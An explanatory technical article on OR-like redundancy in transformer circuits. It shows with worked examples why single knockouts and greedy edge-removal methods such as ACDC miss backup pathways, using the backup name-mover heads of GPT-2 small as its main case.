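# OR-like redundancy in neural networks and why single and greedy ablation miss it

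## What ablation measures, and why an OR hides its inputs

OR-like redundancy occurs in a neural network when any one of several parts is enough to produce a given behaviour. The name comes from the OR gate in digital logic, whose output is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. This redundancy is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which parts of a trained network do what, because researchers learn about a part mostly by disabling it and watching the output. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour, disabling only one changes little, so someone who tests them one at a time may well conclude that neither matters.

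### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then runs the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between token positions, followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

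*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads and MLPs as reading from and adding to a shared running total, the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added. Heads within a layer run in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. A later component receives only the total, so if two heads write the same information, either can supply it.

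A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. Its nodes are components (parts that can be disabled separately, here usually a head or an MLP), and its edges are the connections that carry one component's output into another or into the final output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers commonly study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A circuit is a subset of these components and edges that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers usually find one by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success, deciding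 how finely to divide the network, and then disabling parts until only those that matter remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step by testing edges one after another.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines a much-studied behaviour in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measures success by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in the intact model, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

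### Ways of disabling a component

Ablation, or knockout, means replacing a component's activation (the vector it outputs on a given input) with something less informative. Several replacements are possible, and they sometimes give different results.

The simplest replacement value is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head then does damage unrelated to the information it carried. Zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar but removed the information that one name appears twice. A third option, resample or interchange ablation, substitutes the component's activation on one other input. Conmy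 and colleagues prefer it because they argue that zeros and averages push a model into states that no real input would produce.

Resampling requires a pair of inputs, and the pair determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" as the clean input and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Both are English statements about a landmark's location, so swapping activations between the runs affects only the components that deal with which landmark it is.

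The swap can go in either direction. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean input, pastes in activations from the corrupted run, and sees which ones break the answer "Rome". In denoising, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted input, pastes in clean activations, and sees which ones restore "Rome". Noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, which simple logic gates can illustrate.

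### Three gates with both inputs on

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways components can jointly feed a later one: OR, where any one input suffices; AND, where every input is needed; and additive, where each input contributes its own share. The table uses two inputs, A and B, each worth 1 when on and 0 when knocked out. It gives the drop in output from its value with both on.

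| Gate | Output with both on | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is the effect of the joint knockout minus the sum of the two separate effects. For OR that is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1, and for AND it is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. It also measures how much A's effect changes once B is gone. In the OR gate, knocking out A has no effect while B is present but changes the output from 1 to 0 when B is absent. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that, for any number of components, the effect of a joint knockout equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for each subset of two or more. Single knockouts don't measure these interaction terms, so even an accurate list of single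 effects need not predict the effect of knocking out several components at once.

The zeros in the OR row are correct measurements, but they don't show that A does nothing. A single knockout compares the whole model with the model minus A, so it tests whether A is necessary *while everything else is still running*. Measuring what A contributes without B requires turning B off, then comparing the model with and without A.

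Denoising starts with both inputs off, so restoring either input of the OR gate raises the output from 0 to 1, and both inputs are detected. It misses the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted. Noising has the opposite weakness, so researchers can sort edges into gate types by running both procedures. Denoising can also miss components that act early in the network. A restored component carries clean information from everything upstream of it, so restoring one late component can recover the whole behaviour without revealing the earlier components that did most of the computation.

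Single knockouts can also make a component look necessary when the circuit works without it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) builds a toy circuit from three nodes joined by exclusive-or, a gate that is on when an odd number of its inputs is on. One node carries the right answer, and the other two carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal, which cancel. Removing one copy leaves the other to corrupt the answer, but removing both leaves the answer correct.

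### Redundancy by degrees

Perfect OR gates are probably rare in trained networks. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select for exact duplicates, though they think redundancy is more likely when researchers look at only a narrow part of what a model does, as here. A surplus is more realistic. Suppose three components each supply 0.5 and the output is their sum capped at 1, or min(1, a + b + c). With all three on, the sum is 1.5 and the output is 1.

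- Remove one: the sum is 1.0, the output is still 1, and the cost is 0.
- Remove two: the sum is 0.5, and the cost is 0.5.
- Remove all three: the cost is 1.

Any two of the three components here are sufficient for the full output, but no single one is sufficient or necessary. Each pair has a cross-interaction of 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, and the three together have 1 − 0 = +1. The three pairs add up to 1.5, which is more than the total of 1, so the three-way term is −0.5 under the rule of Vaidvanathan and colleagues. Pairwise measurements alone would find this redundancy but overstate it.

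If each contribution shrinks to 0.4, the case looks more like real data. The contributions sum to 1.2 but the output is capped at 1, so removing one component leaves 0.8 and lowers the output by 0.2. Removing two lowers it by 0.6, and removing all three lowers it by 1. Single knockouts now give each component a small score instead of none, but the three scores add up to only 0.6, while the true joint effect is 1. Chen and colleagues note that removing an edge from an OR gate may change the output by too little to count. Backup heads, which take over part of a task after other heads are removed, behave similarly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. The remaining 0.3 is usually still visible, so how much a single knockout misses depends on how strict the experimenter's threshold is.

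So finding that each part seems dispensable but all of them together are not is weaker evidence for redundancy than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-2 small still did the name task well after they knocked out any single MLP except the first, but could not do it at all after they knocked out every MLP beyond the first. Eleven small losses that simply add up could produce the same pattern. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports that blocking the connections through which a language model reads a name lowered the model's reliance on that name by up to 41.2 percentage points when done in a single layer, and that no single layer matched the effect of blocking a window of four. The paper calls this redundant reading, but blocking four layers would also have a larger effect than blocking one if the effects simply added up. The test is whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of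 the separate ones. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) made that comparison for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Knocking out a whole group of connected heads destroyed far more of the ability than the sum of the losses from separately knocking out the five best-known induction heads and the rest of the group.

Even that comparison can mislead if the measure of success has a ceiling. Imagine three heads that each add 2 to the logit difference between two names, with no redundancy between them. When the logit difference is converted to a probability, the intact model scores 99.8%. It scores 98.2% without one head, 88.1% without two, and 50% without all three. Removing any one head lowers the score by about 1.6 points, and removing all three lowers it by almost 50. This looks very much like an OR gate, but the joint drop exceeds the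 sum of the single drops only because of the conversion to probabilities. In logits, the drops are 2, 4 and 6. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for roughly this reason, since contributions to the residual stream mostly add up on that scale.

Older pruning results are ambiguous in the same way. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) reports that a large percentage of the attention heads in trained models can be removed at test time with no significant loss of performance. Some of those heads may have done nothing useful, while others may have done work that the remaining heads could also do.

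### Faithful but incomplete

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, and count the circuit as faithful if the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. To show what this test misses, they imagine a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, whose outputs are combined by an OR. If a working output is 1, then F(M) and F(C₁) are both 1 and the gap is 0, so C₁ is rated perfectly faithful even though it leaves out half of what the model uses.

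Completeness is a further requirement, that a circuit contain everything that matters. Wang and colleagues test it by ablating the same parts of the circuit and the model and checking that the two still agree. For every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). In the example, if K is all of C₁, the circuit is empty and scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 1. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) states the idea of relevance behind this test. A parameter is relevant if changing it alters the behaviour of some ablated version of the model, even if changing it in the intact model does nothing.

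That standard is too demanding to check exhaustively, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Chen and colleagues therefore adopt a test from earlier work that takes less compute. It removes the whole circuit from the model once and checks that performance collapses. They use a small network to show how this test differs from faithfulness. Inputs A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, and A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate. The network's output is the sum of the two gates, so it is 2 when all four inputs are on.

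If we keep only A₁, A₂ and A₃, the output is still 2, so this circuit is perfectly faithful. But if we remove those three from the full network, the output only falls to 1, because A₄ keeps the OR gate on by itself. Removing A₁, A₃ and A₄ instead brings the output to 0, so a circuit made of those three passes the removal test. On their own, though, they produce only 1, because the AND gate lacks A₂. A circuit can therefore pass the faithfulness test without one of the OR inputs, or the removal test without one of the AND inputs, but it needs all four inputs to pass both.

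### When one pathway is enough

An incomplete circuit can still serve its purpose. If the aim is to explain one way the model gets its answer, one sufficient pathway is enough, and a second that does the same thing may add little. A second pathway is even less useful to someone who wants the smallest network that still performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers often claim only what they test, that a set of components is sufficient, and don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

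Evidence that a set of heads is sufficient for a task does not show that the model needs those heads. Anyone who plans to delete a behaviour, or to monitor the only route by which it arises, needs evidence that the heads are necessary. A faithful circuit also does not show that the parts outside it are unimportant, and the search may not return the same circuit each time. When either input of an OR gate is enough, two runs can keep different inputs, and Chen and colleagues attribute some of the variation that researchers see between runs to incompleteness. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the standard workflow returns a single circuit because it assumes that a single mechanism performs the task.

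Some researchers now test whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, and they do not always find redundancy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its search finds circuits that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so it follows the search with knockouts. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges together brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model tested, whereas removing other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. This control is needed because removing enough of any network will break whatever it does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), removing each circuit from the model left accuracy at 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits and at 0.44% for the other six.

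Removing a circuit can damage other tasks even when the circuit has passed a test of necessity for its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits that had passed such tests and found that, at the level of heads and MLPs, circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. Removing one circuit damaged other tasks as much as its own.

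## A toy transformer with one OR gate, and what greedy edge removal keeps

Testing whether a search method misses backup pathways requires knowing the true circuit in advance. Circuits worked out by hand in real language models are a poor guide. Conmy and colleagues used several of them to score ACDC, and they warn that these circuits probably include some edges that don't matter and omit some that do. If a circuit omits a backup, a method that also misses it is not penalized. So in an appendix to their 2023 paper, they built a tiny transformer around a single OR gate and tested ACDC and two older pruning methods that they had adapted for finding circuits. None of the three recovered both of the gate's inputs.

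### The gate

The model has one layer, with two attention heads followed by an MLP. Its residual stream is a single number instead of the usual vector of hundreds. Call the heads' outputs x and y. The MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU is a function that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs:

| x | y | 1 − x − y | ReLU(1 − x − y) | Output |
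|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With one head on, the expression inside the ReLU is 0. Turning on the second head lowers it to −1, which the ReLU also maps to 0, so the second head adds nothing. The formula equals min(1, x + y), which is the capped sum from the previous section with two components that each supply the full amount.

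Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on one prompt, on which both heads output 1, and ablated by setting activations to zero. The heads output 1 because of their bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input. A correct circuit therefore contains the two heads and the MLP but not the input. Resample ablation would be useless here because the heads would also output 1 on any other prompt. The usual objection that zero is arbitrary doesn't apply, because zero is the gate's "off" value.

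### ACDC step by step

ACDC scores a subgraph by the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the subgraph's. If token t has probability P(t) in the full model and Q(t) in the subgraph, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The experimenter supplies prompts, replacement activations and a threshold τ greater than 0.

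1. Start with the whole graph as the current subgraph, with its nodes sorted from output to input.
2. Take the first node and list the edges that enter it.
3. Cut one of those edges provisionally, so that the node receives the sender's ablated activation instead of the real one, and run the model.
4. Compute the KL divergence from the full model and subtract its value before the cut. If the increase is less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
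5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node, until no nodes remain.

The search is greedy because it never reconsiders a deletion. Each test runs on a subgraph that lacks every edge deleted so far. This keeps the search to one test per edge, or about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small, whereas testing every pair of edges would take over 500 million.

The toy gate outputs a number, not a probability distribution, so the trace below uses the absolute difference from the full model's output of 1 instead of the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.1.

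| Edge tested | Sum reaching the MLP | Output | Increase in difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP → output | 2 | 0 | 1 | keep |
| First head → MLP | 1 | 1 | 0 | delete |
| Second head → MLP | 0 | 0 | 1 | keep |

Cutting the first head changes nothing because the second is still on. By the time ACDC tests the second head, the first is gone, so the second is now necessary and ACDC keeps it. If ACDC starts with the second head, it keeps the first instead, as Chen and colleagues also show by tracing both orders. Conmy and colleagues likewise observed that ACDC recovered exactly one of the OR gate's two inputs.

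A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the first cut raises the difference by exactly 0, which is below any positive τ. A faithfulness test would not have helped either, because the one-input circuit passes it perfectly. The greedy search still does better here than single knockouts, which would find neither head. Once the search has deleted the first head, removing the second raises the difference.

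By the same reasoning, with a ten-input OR gate, ACDC deletes the first nine inputs it tests and keeps the last. With an AND gate, it keeps every input, because cutting any one turns the output off and ACDC restores that edge before testing the next. It also keeps every input to an additive gate in this trace, since each cut changes the output by 1 regardless of earlier cuts.

The threshold does matter when redundancy is partial. In the earlier example, three components each supply 0.4 and their sum is capped at 1, so cutting the first lowers the total by 0.2. With τ = 0.1, ACDC keeps the first component, and keeps the other two for the same reason. With τ = 0.3, it deletes the first. Cutting either of the others would then lower the total by 0.4, so both stay.

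The result also depends on the prompts. Both heads are on in the one prompt Conmy and colleagues used. Suppose the set also included two more prompts, one with only the first head on and one with only the second on. Cutting either head would then turn the output off on one prompt in three, for an average increase of 0.33, so ACDC would keep both. Ablation therefore misses inputs to an OR gate only to the extent that they are on together in the data, which is more likely with a narrow set of prompts.

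### How a whole chain disappears

In the toy model the deleted pathway is one edge long. Pathways in real networks can run through several layers, and a constructed example shows what happens to them. Let a source X feed an OR gate G through two chains, X → A1 → A2 → G and X → B1 → B2 → G. Every component simply passes on a 1, and ablation replaces it with 0. Starting from the output, ACDC might test the edges in this order:

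| Edge tested | Effect of cutting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| G → output | output turns off | keep |
| B2 → G | none, because A2 still keeps G on | delete |
| A2 → G | output turns off | keep |
| B1 → B2 | none, because B2 no longer feeds anything | delete |
| A1 → A2 | output turns off | keep |
| X → B1 | none, because B1 no longer feeds anything | delete |
| X → A1 | output turns off | keep |

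ACDC removes all three B edges, and the KL divergence stays at 0 throughout. Only the first removal gives any information about the network. Once B2 → G is gone, nothing earlier in the chain can reach the output, so removing B1 → B2 or X → B1 cannot have an effect. If the chain were ten components long, ACDC would remove all of it because of one test at its end. Working from input to output would not avoid this, because the first cut would remove one of X's two edges and the rest of that chain would then carry nothing.

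A real head usually has other outgoing edges, which makes such a clean loss less likely. In GPT-2 small, if we count each head as one node and number the layers from 0, a head in layer 9 has 28 outgoing edges, which go to the MLP in its own layer, the 12 heads and one MLP in each of layers 10 and 11, and the output. Suppose B1 also feeds another component, C, that the behaviour needs. ACDC then keeps B1 → C and X → B1, and deletes only B1 → B2 and B2 → G. The resulting circuit includes B1 but doesn't show that B1 supports a second route to G. Components that serve only the backup route, such as B2, are missing from the circuit.

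### A gradient measured on a flat stretch

The second method in the test was the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which comes from the work by Michel and colleagues on removing attention heads. HISP doesn't ablate anything. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the measure of success changes when a component's output changes very slightly. The score for a component is

|(activation − ablated activation) × gradient|

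averaged over the prompts, with a dot product where the activations are vectors. This amounts to taking the slope at the model's normal state and assuming that it holds all the way to the ablated value. HISP then ranks the components and keeps the top k.

Conmy and colleagues report that HISP found neither input to the OR gate. It missed both because their scores are zero. With u = 1 − x − y, the output is 1 − ReLU(u). Increasing x lowers u by the same amount, so the slope of the output with respect to x is 1 where u is positive and 0 where u is negative. At x = y = 1, u is −1 and the slope is 0. The first head's score is therefore |(1 − 0) × 0| = 0, and the second head's is the same by symmetry. HISP instead returned the input node, which the gate doesn't use but the method includes by default.

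This weakness was already known from interpretability research on how much each input to a network contributes to its output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a small network that saturates in the same way. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, replaces the gradient with the total change from a reference state. If the reference for the toy gate is x = y = 0, then u falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while ReLU(u) falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio is one half, so each head gets a credit of 0.5 for the output.

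Shrikumar and colleagues note that integrated gradients, an existing method, also deals with saturation but takes more computation. It averages the gradient while scaling the inputs up together from the reference. When both heads are at a fraction s of their full value, their sum is 2s, so the gradient for each head is 1 until s reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which again averages to 0.5. Both methods detect the two heads because they compare the intact state with one in which both heads are off, rather than just one.

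These scores don't reveal the gate, though. An additive component that computed 0.5x + 0.5y would also give each head a score of 0.5, even though neither input alone would be enough. So an attribution score can keep a redundant head from being discarded without showing that it is redundant. This matters because gradient-based scores have become common in circuit discovery. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG, which scores edges using integrated gradients, is generally the strongest automated method on the MIB benchmark for circuit discovery.

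### A learned mask

Subnetwork Probing, the third method, trains masks for all components together, so it has no testing order. Each mask is a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component passes on its real activation, at 0 its ablated one, and in between a mixture of the two. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's output close to the original, with a penalty for using more components. The experimenter sets the strength of this penalty. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

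It found one of the two heads, along with several nodes that don't belong in the circuit. The input node was included by default, as with HISP. Conmy and colleagues say they are unsure why the method also selected the first head's key and value inputs. A head uses its keys to decide which tokens to read from and its values to decide what to copy from them, and neither matters when the head's output is constant.

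The missing head is easier to explain, because the method's objective rewards dropping it, however well the training explores the alternatives. Suppose the loss is λ for each head kept, plus the difference between the output and the correct output. This simplifies the real training objective but keeps its two parts. Keeping both heads gives a loss of 2λ, keeping one gives λ, and keeping neither gives 1, so keeping one gives the lowest loss for any λ between 0 and 1.

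So replacing the greedy search with a better one isn't enough. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise ACDC for judging edges individually, which misses how they interact. Their method learns a mask for every edge at once, and in GPT-2 small it found circuits with less than half as many edges as earlier methods at equal faithfulness. But it also minimises the KL divergence while requiring a given share of edges to be removed. On the toy gate, if that share is high enough to force an edge out, the best solution is still to remove one of the heads, since that doesn't increase the divergence. Any method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit will do the same, because that circuit has only one of the two inputs. Recovering both inputs requires a different aim, such as completeness.

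### Testing order in trained models

If trained models contain anything like OR gates, the circuits ACDC finds in them should depend on the order in which it tests edges. Conmy and colleagues found one such case when they ran ACDC on induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and 305 edges. In their other experiments, ACDC tested the heads within a layer from the highest index to the lowest, but on induction they found that going from the lowest to the highest was important for getting better results. A head's index is only a label, so there is no principled reason to prefer either order.

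Later work suggests that this effect is not limited to one small model. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the order, whether reversed, random or by index, significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They shuffled the order of heads within each layer and kept everything else the same, including the threshold. With resample ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges, about half of a typical circuit, appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. With zero ablation, the circuits had about 2,195 edges on average, but only 302, about a seventh, appeared in every run.

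This is not a reliable measure of how many OR gates the model contains, because order can matter even without redundancy. The KL divergence can make purely additive parts look redundant, as the conversion to probabilities did in the previous section. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between two names, for a total of 4, and the model considers no other tokens. Removing one head raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.073. Removing the second as well raises it to 0.603, an increase of 0.530. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, just as it does with the toy gate. The second removal has a larger effect only because the KL divergence rises faster as the output moves further from the original.

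The logit difference avoids that curve but caused another problem. Conmy and colleagues tried a version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on the name task, and in a single run the subgraph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a reference value of 3.55. They also considered a rule that would match the model's logit difference instead of maximising the subgraph's. Under that rule, when the subgraph is above the target, ACDC removes components it would have kept if the subgraph had been below the target. They say this makes runs inconsistent and more dependent on testing order. A circuit that changes with testing order is therefore a reason to check for redundancy with a joint knockout scored in logits.

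### Easy fixes and other priorities

Conmy and colleagues write that the OR gate problem has many easy fixes, though they don't list any. They say future work should prioritize explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements to the algorithms would help most. As an example, they cite follow-up work that scored edges with approximate gradients and proved very effective even though it was no better at finding OR gates.

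For the toy model they are surely right. One could add prompts on which only one head is on, as above, or run ACDC twice with the order reversed and combine the two results. The second approach recovers both heads of the gate and both chains of the constructed example. But it misses at least one of three redundant inputs, since two runs keep at most two of them. It also scales badly to a real model, where the combined circuit includes every edge that any run kept. In the reordering experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues, combining the runs gave 608 edges, over 70% more than the average circuit. The combined set also doesn't show which edges belong to a backup pathway and which were kept because of the way the KL divergence accumulates.

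ACDC's other results in 2023 gave some reason to investigate other problems before this one. With zero ablation, it perfectly recovered the circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, it selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name task, all nine heads in its main example belonged to the published circuit of 26. But these checks mostly show that the edges ACDC keeps are real, and missing a backup pathway is the opposite error. How much that error matters depends on how often trained models contain something like the toy gate. The published circuit for the name task already included heads that seemed to work this way.

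## The backup name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has heads that take over copying a name to the output when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2023) found them while checking their account of how the model does the name task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) call this the first known example of self-repair, a change in other components' contributions that offsets part of the loss from an ablation.

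### The task and the circuit

The name task is called indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

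One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this, and sort the heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0. A head "attends" to a token when it reads information from that token's position.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
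|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | produce a similar signal with the help of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
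| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute more to the answer without the name movers |

The main route runs from the duplicate-token heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and it mostly carries the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the replacement carried the right position but a random name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it carried the right name but the wrong position, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John".

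"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, it ran the model on the original sentence but replaced what that head sends straight to the output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Every other head kept its original output, so the measurement captured how much the head was writing even if other heads would have made up for its loss. But it only measured what the head wrote in the intact model, so a backup that normally writes little got a low score.

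Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive direct effects. On average, they placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the internal vectors for various names through each head's weights and checked whether the original name was among the five tokens the result favoured most. This happened more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

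### Removing all three name movers

Since each class contained several heads that did similar work, Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some copies of the name movers. They checked as follows:

1. They knocked out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in the same run, using mean ablation.
2. They measured the logit difference again. It was only 5% lower, or about 3.38 instead of 3.56.
3. With the three heads still disabled, they repeated path patching on the remaining heads to get each one's new direct effect.
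4. They compared these effects with those in the intact model.

The small drop was surprising because these three heads were the main ones writing the right name to the output. The repeated measurement showed that heads that had contributed slightly before the knockout compensated by becoming the main contributors. The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less, and one of them, 10.7, now supported it. McDougall and colleagues later attributed 39% of the self-repair to these two negative heads.

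Wang and colleagues classified a head as a backup if its direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2% and it didn't already belong to another class. The second condition excluded some S-inhibition heads that also had a positive effect, leaving eight backups. They describe the choice as arbitrary and say that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and raised the score of "John", the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John", but the paper is inconsistent about whether it copied that name or lowered its score. The four heads' resemblance to name movers may be misleading, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of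 them had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

Wang and colleagues then had to show that each backup belonged in the circuit. A single knockout could not do that, for the same reason that it can't detect one input of an OR gate. Their test of minimality instead asks whether there is some set of other heads whose removal makes the head in question matter. For the backups, that set includes the name movers. The paper's results can be arranged as a sequence in which each row removes one more head from the circuit, with everything outside the circuit already ablated:

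| Head removed | Class | Logit difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | backup | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | backup | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | backup | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | backup | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | backup | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | backup | 0.81 |

The starting value doesn't match the 3.10 that the paper gives elsewhere for the whole circuit, so the changes between rows are more informative than the totals. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.51, and then removing six of the backups lowers it by another 1.30. The other two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, had much smaller effects. Each changed the logit difference by about 0.04, or 1% of the full model's score, under a different set of knockouts.

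In two rows, removing a head has the opposite effect from what its ordinary behaviour would suggest, which shows how much a head's measured importance depends on what else is running. Removing 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.20, even though 9.6 copies the right name. Removing 11.2 lowers the logit difference more than removing any other backup, even though 11.2 pushes the output towards the wrong name in the intact model.

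### Comparing the circuit and the model under the same knockouts

The backups also explain why Wang and colleagues wanted a test of completeness. Their intact circuit scores 0.46 below the full model, a gap of 13%. To check for missing backups, they removed the same subset K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, then measured the size of the new gap, which is the incompleteness score.

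For comparison, *Interpretability in the Wild* runs the test on a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token classes, but no backup or negative name movers.

The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, which Wang and colleagues call comparable to the full circuit's. So a circuit can leave out all eight backups and still look about as faithful as the full one. Leaving out the negative heads probably helps offset the loss of other heads, since negative heads lower the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed both negative heads from the full circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, above the model's own.

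The difference between the two circuits appears when K is the set of three name movers. The model still scores about 3.38 because its backups are intact. The naive circuit has no name movers or backups left to copy "Mary" to the output. The full circuit includes the backups. It loses 0.51 in the table above, compared with about 0.18 for the model, so the gap between the full circuit and the model grows by only about 0.33.

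Wang and colleagues could not test every subset, so they chose K in three ways:

| How they chose K | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random subsets | small gaps | model scores much higher |
| A whole class of heads | small gaps | model scores much higher |
| Greedy search | gaps of up to 3.09 | similarly large gaps |

The greedy search starts with K empty. At each step it draws a random sample of the circuit's remaining heads (ten for the full circuit, five for the naive one) and adds the most damaging head to K. The paper's text defines damage as an increase in the gap between circuit and model, but its pseudocode uses a different criterion and picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the largest gaps.

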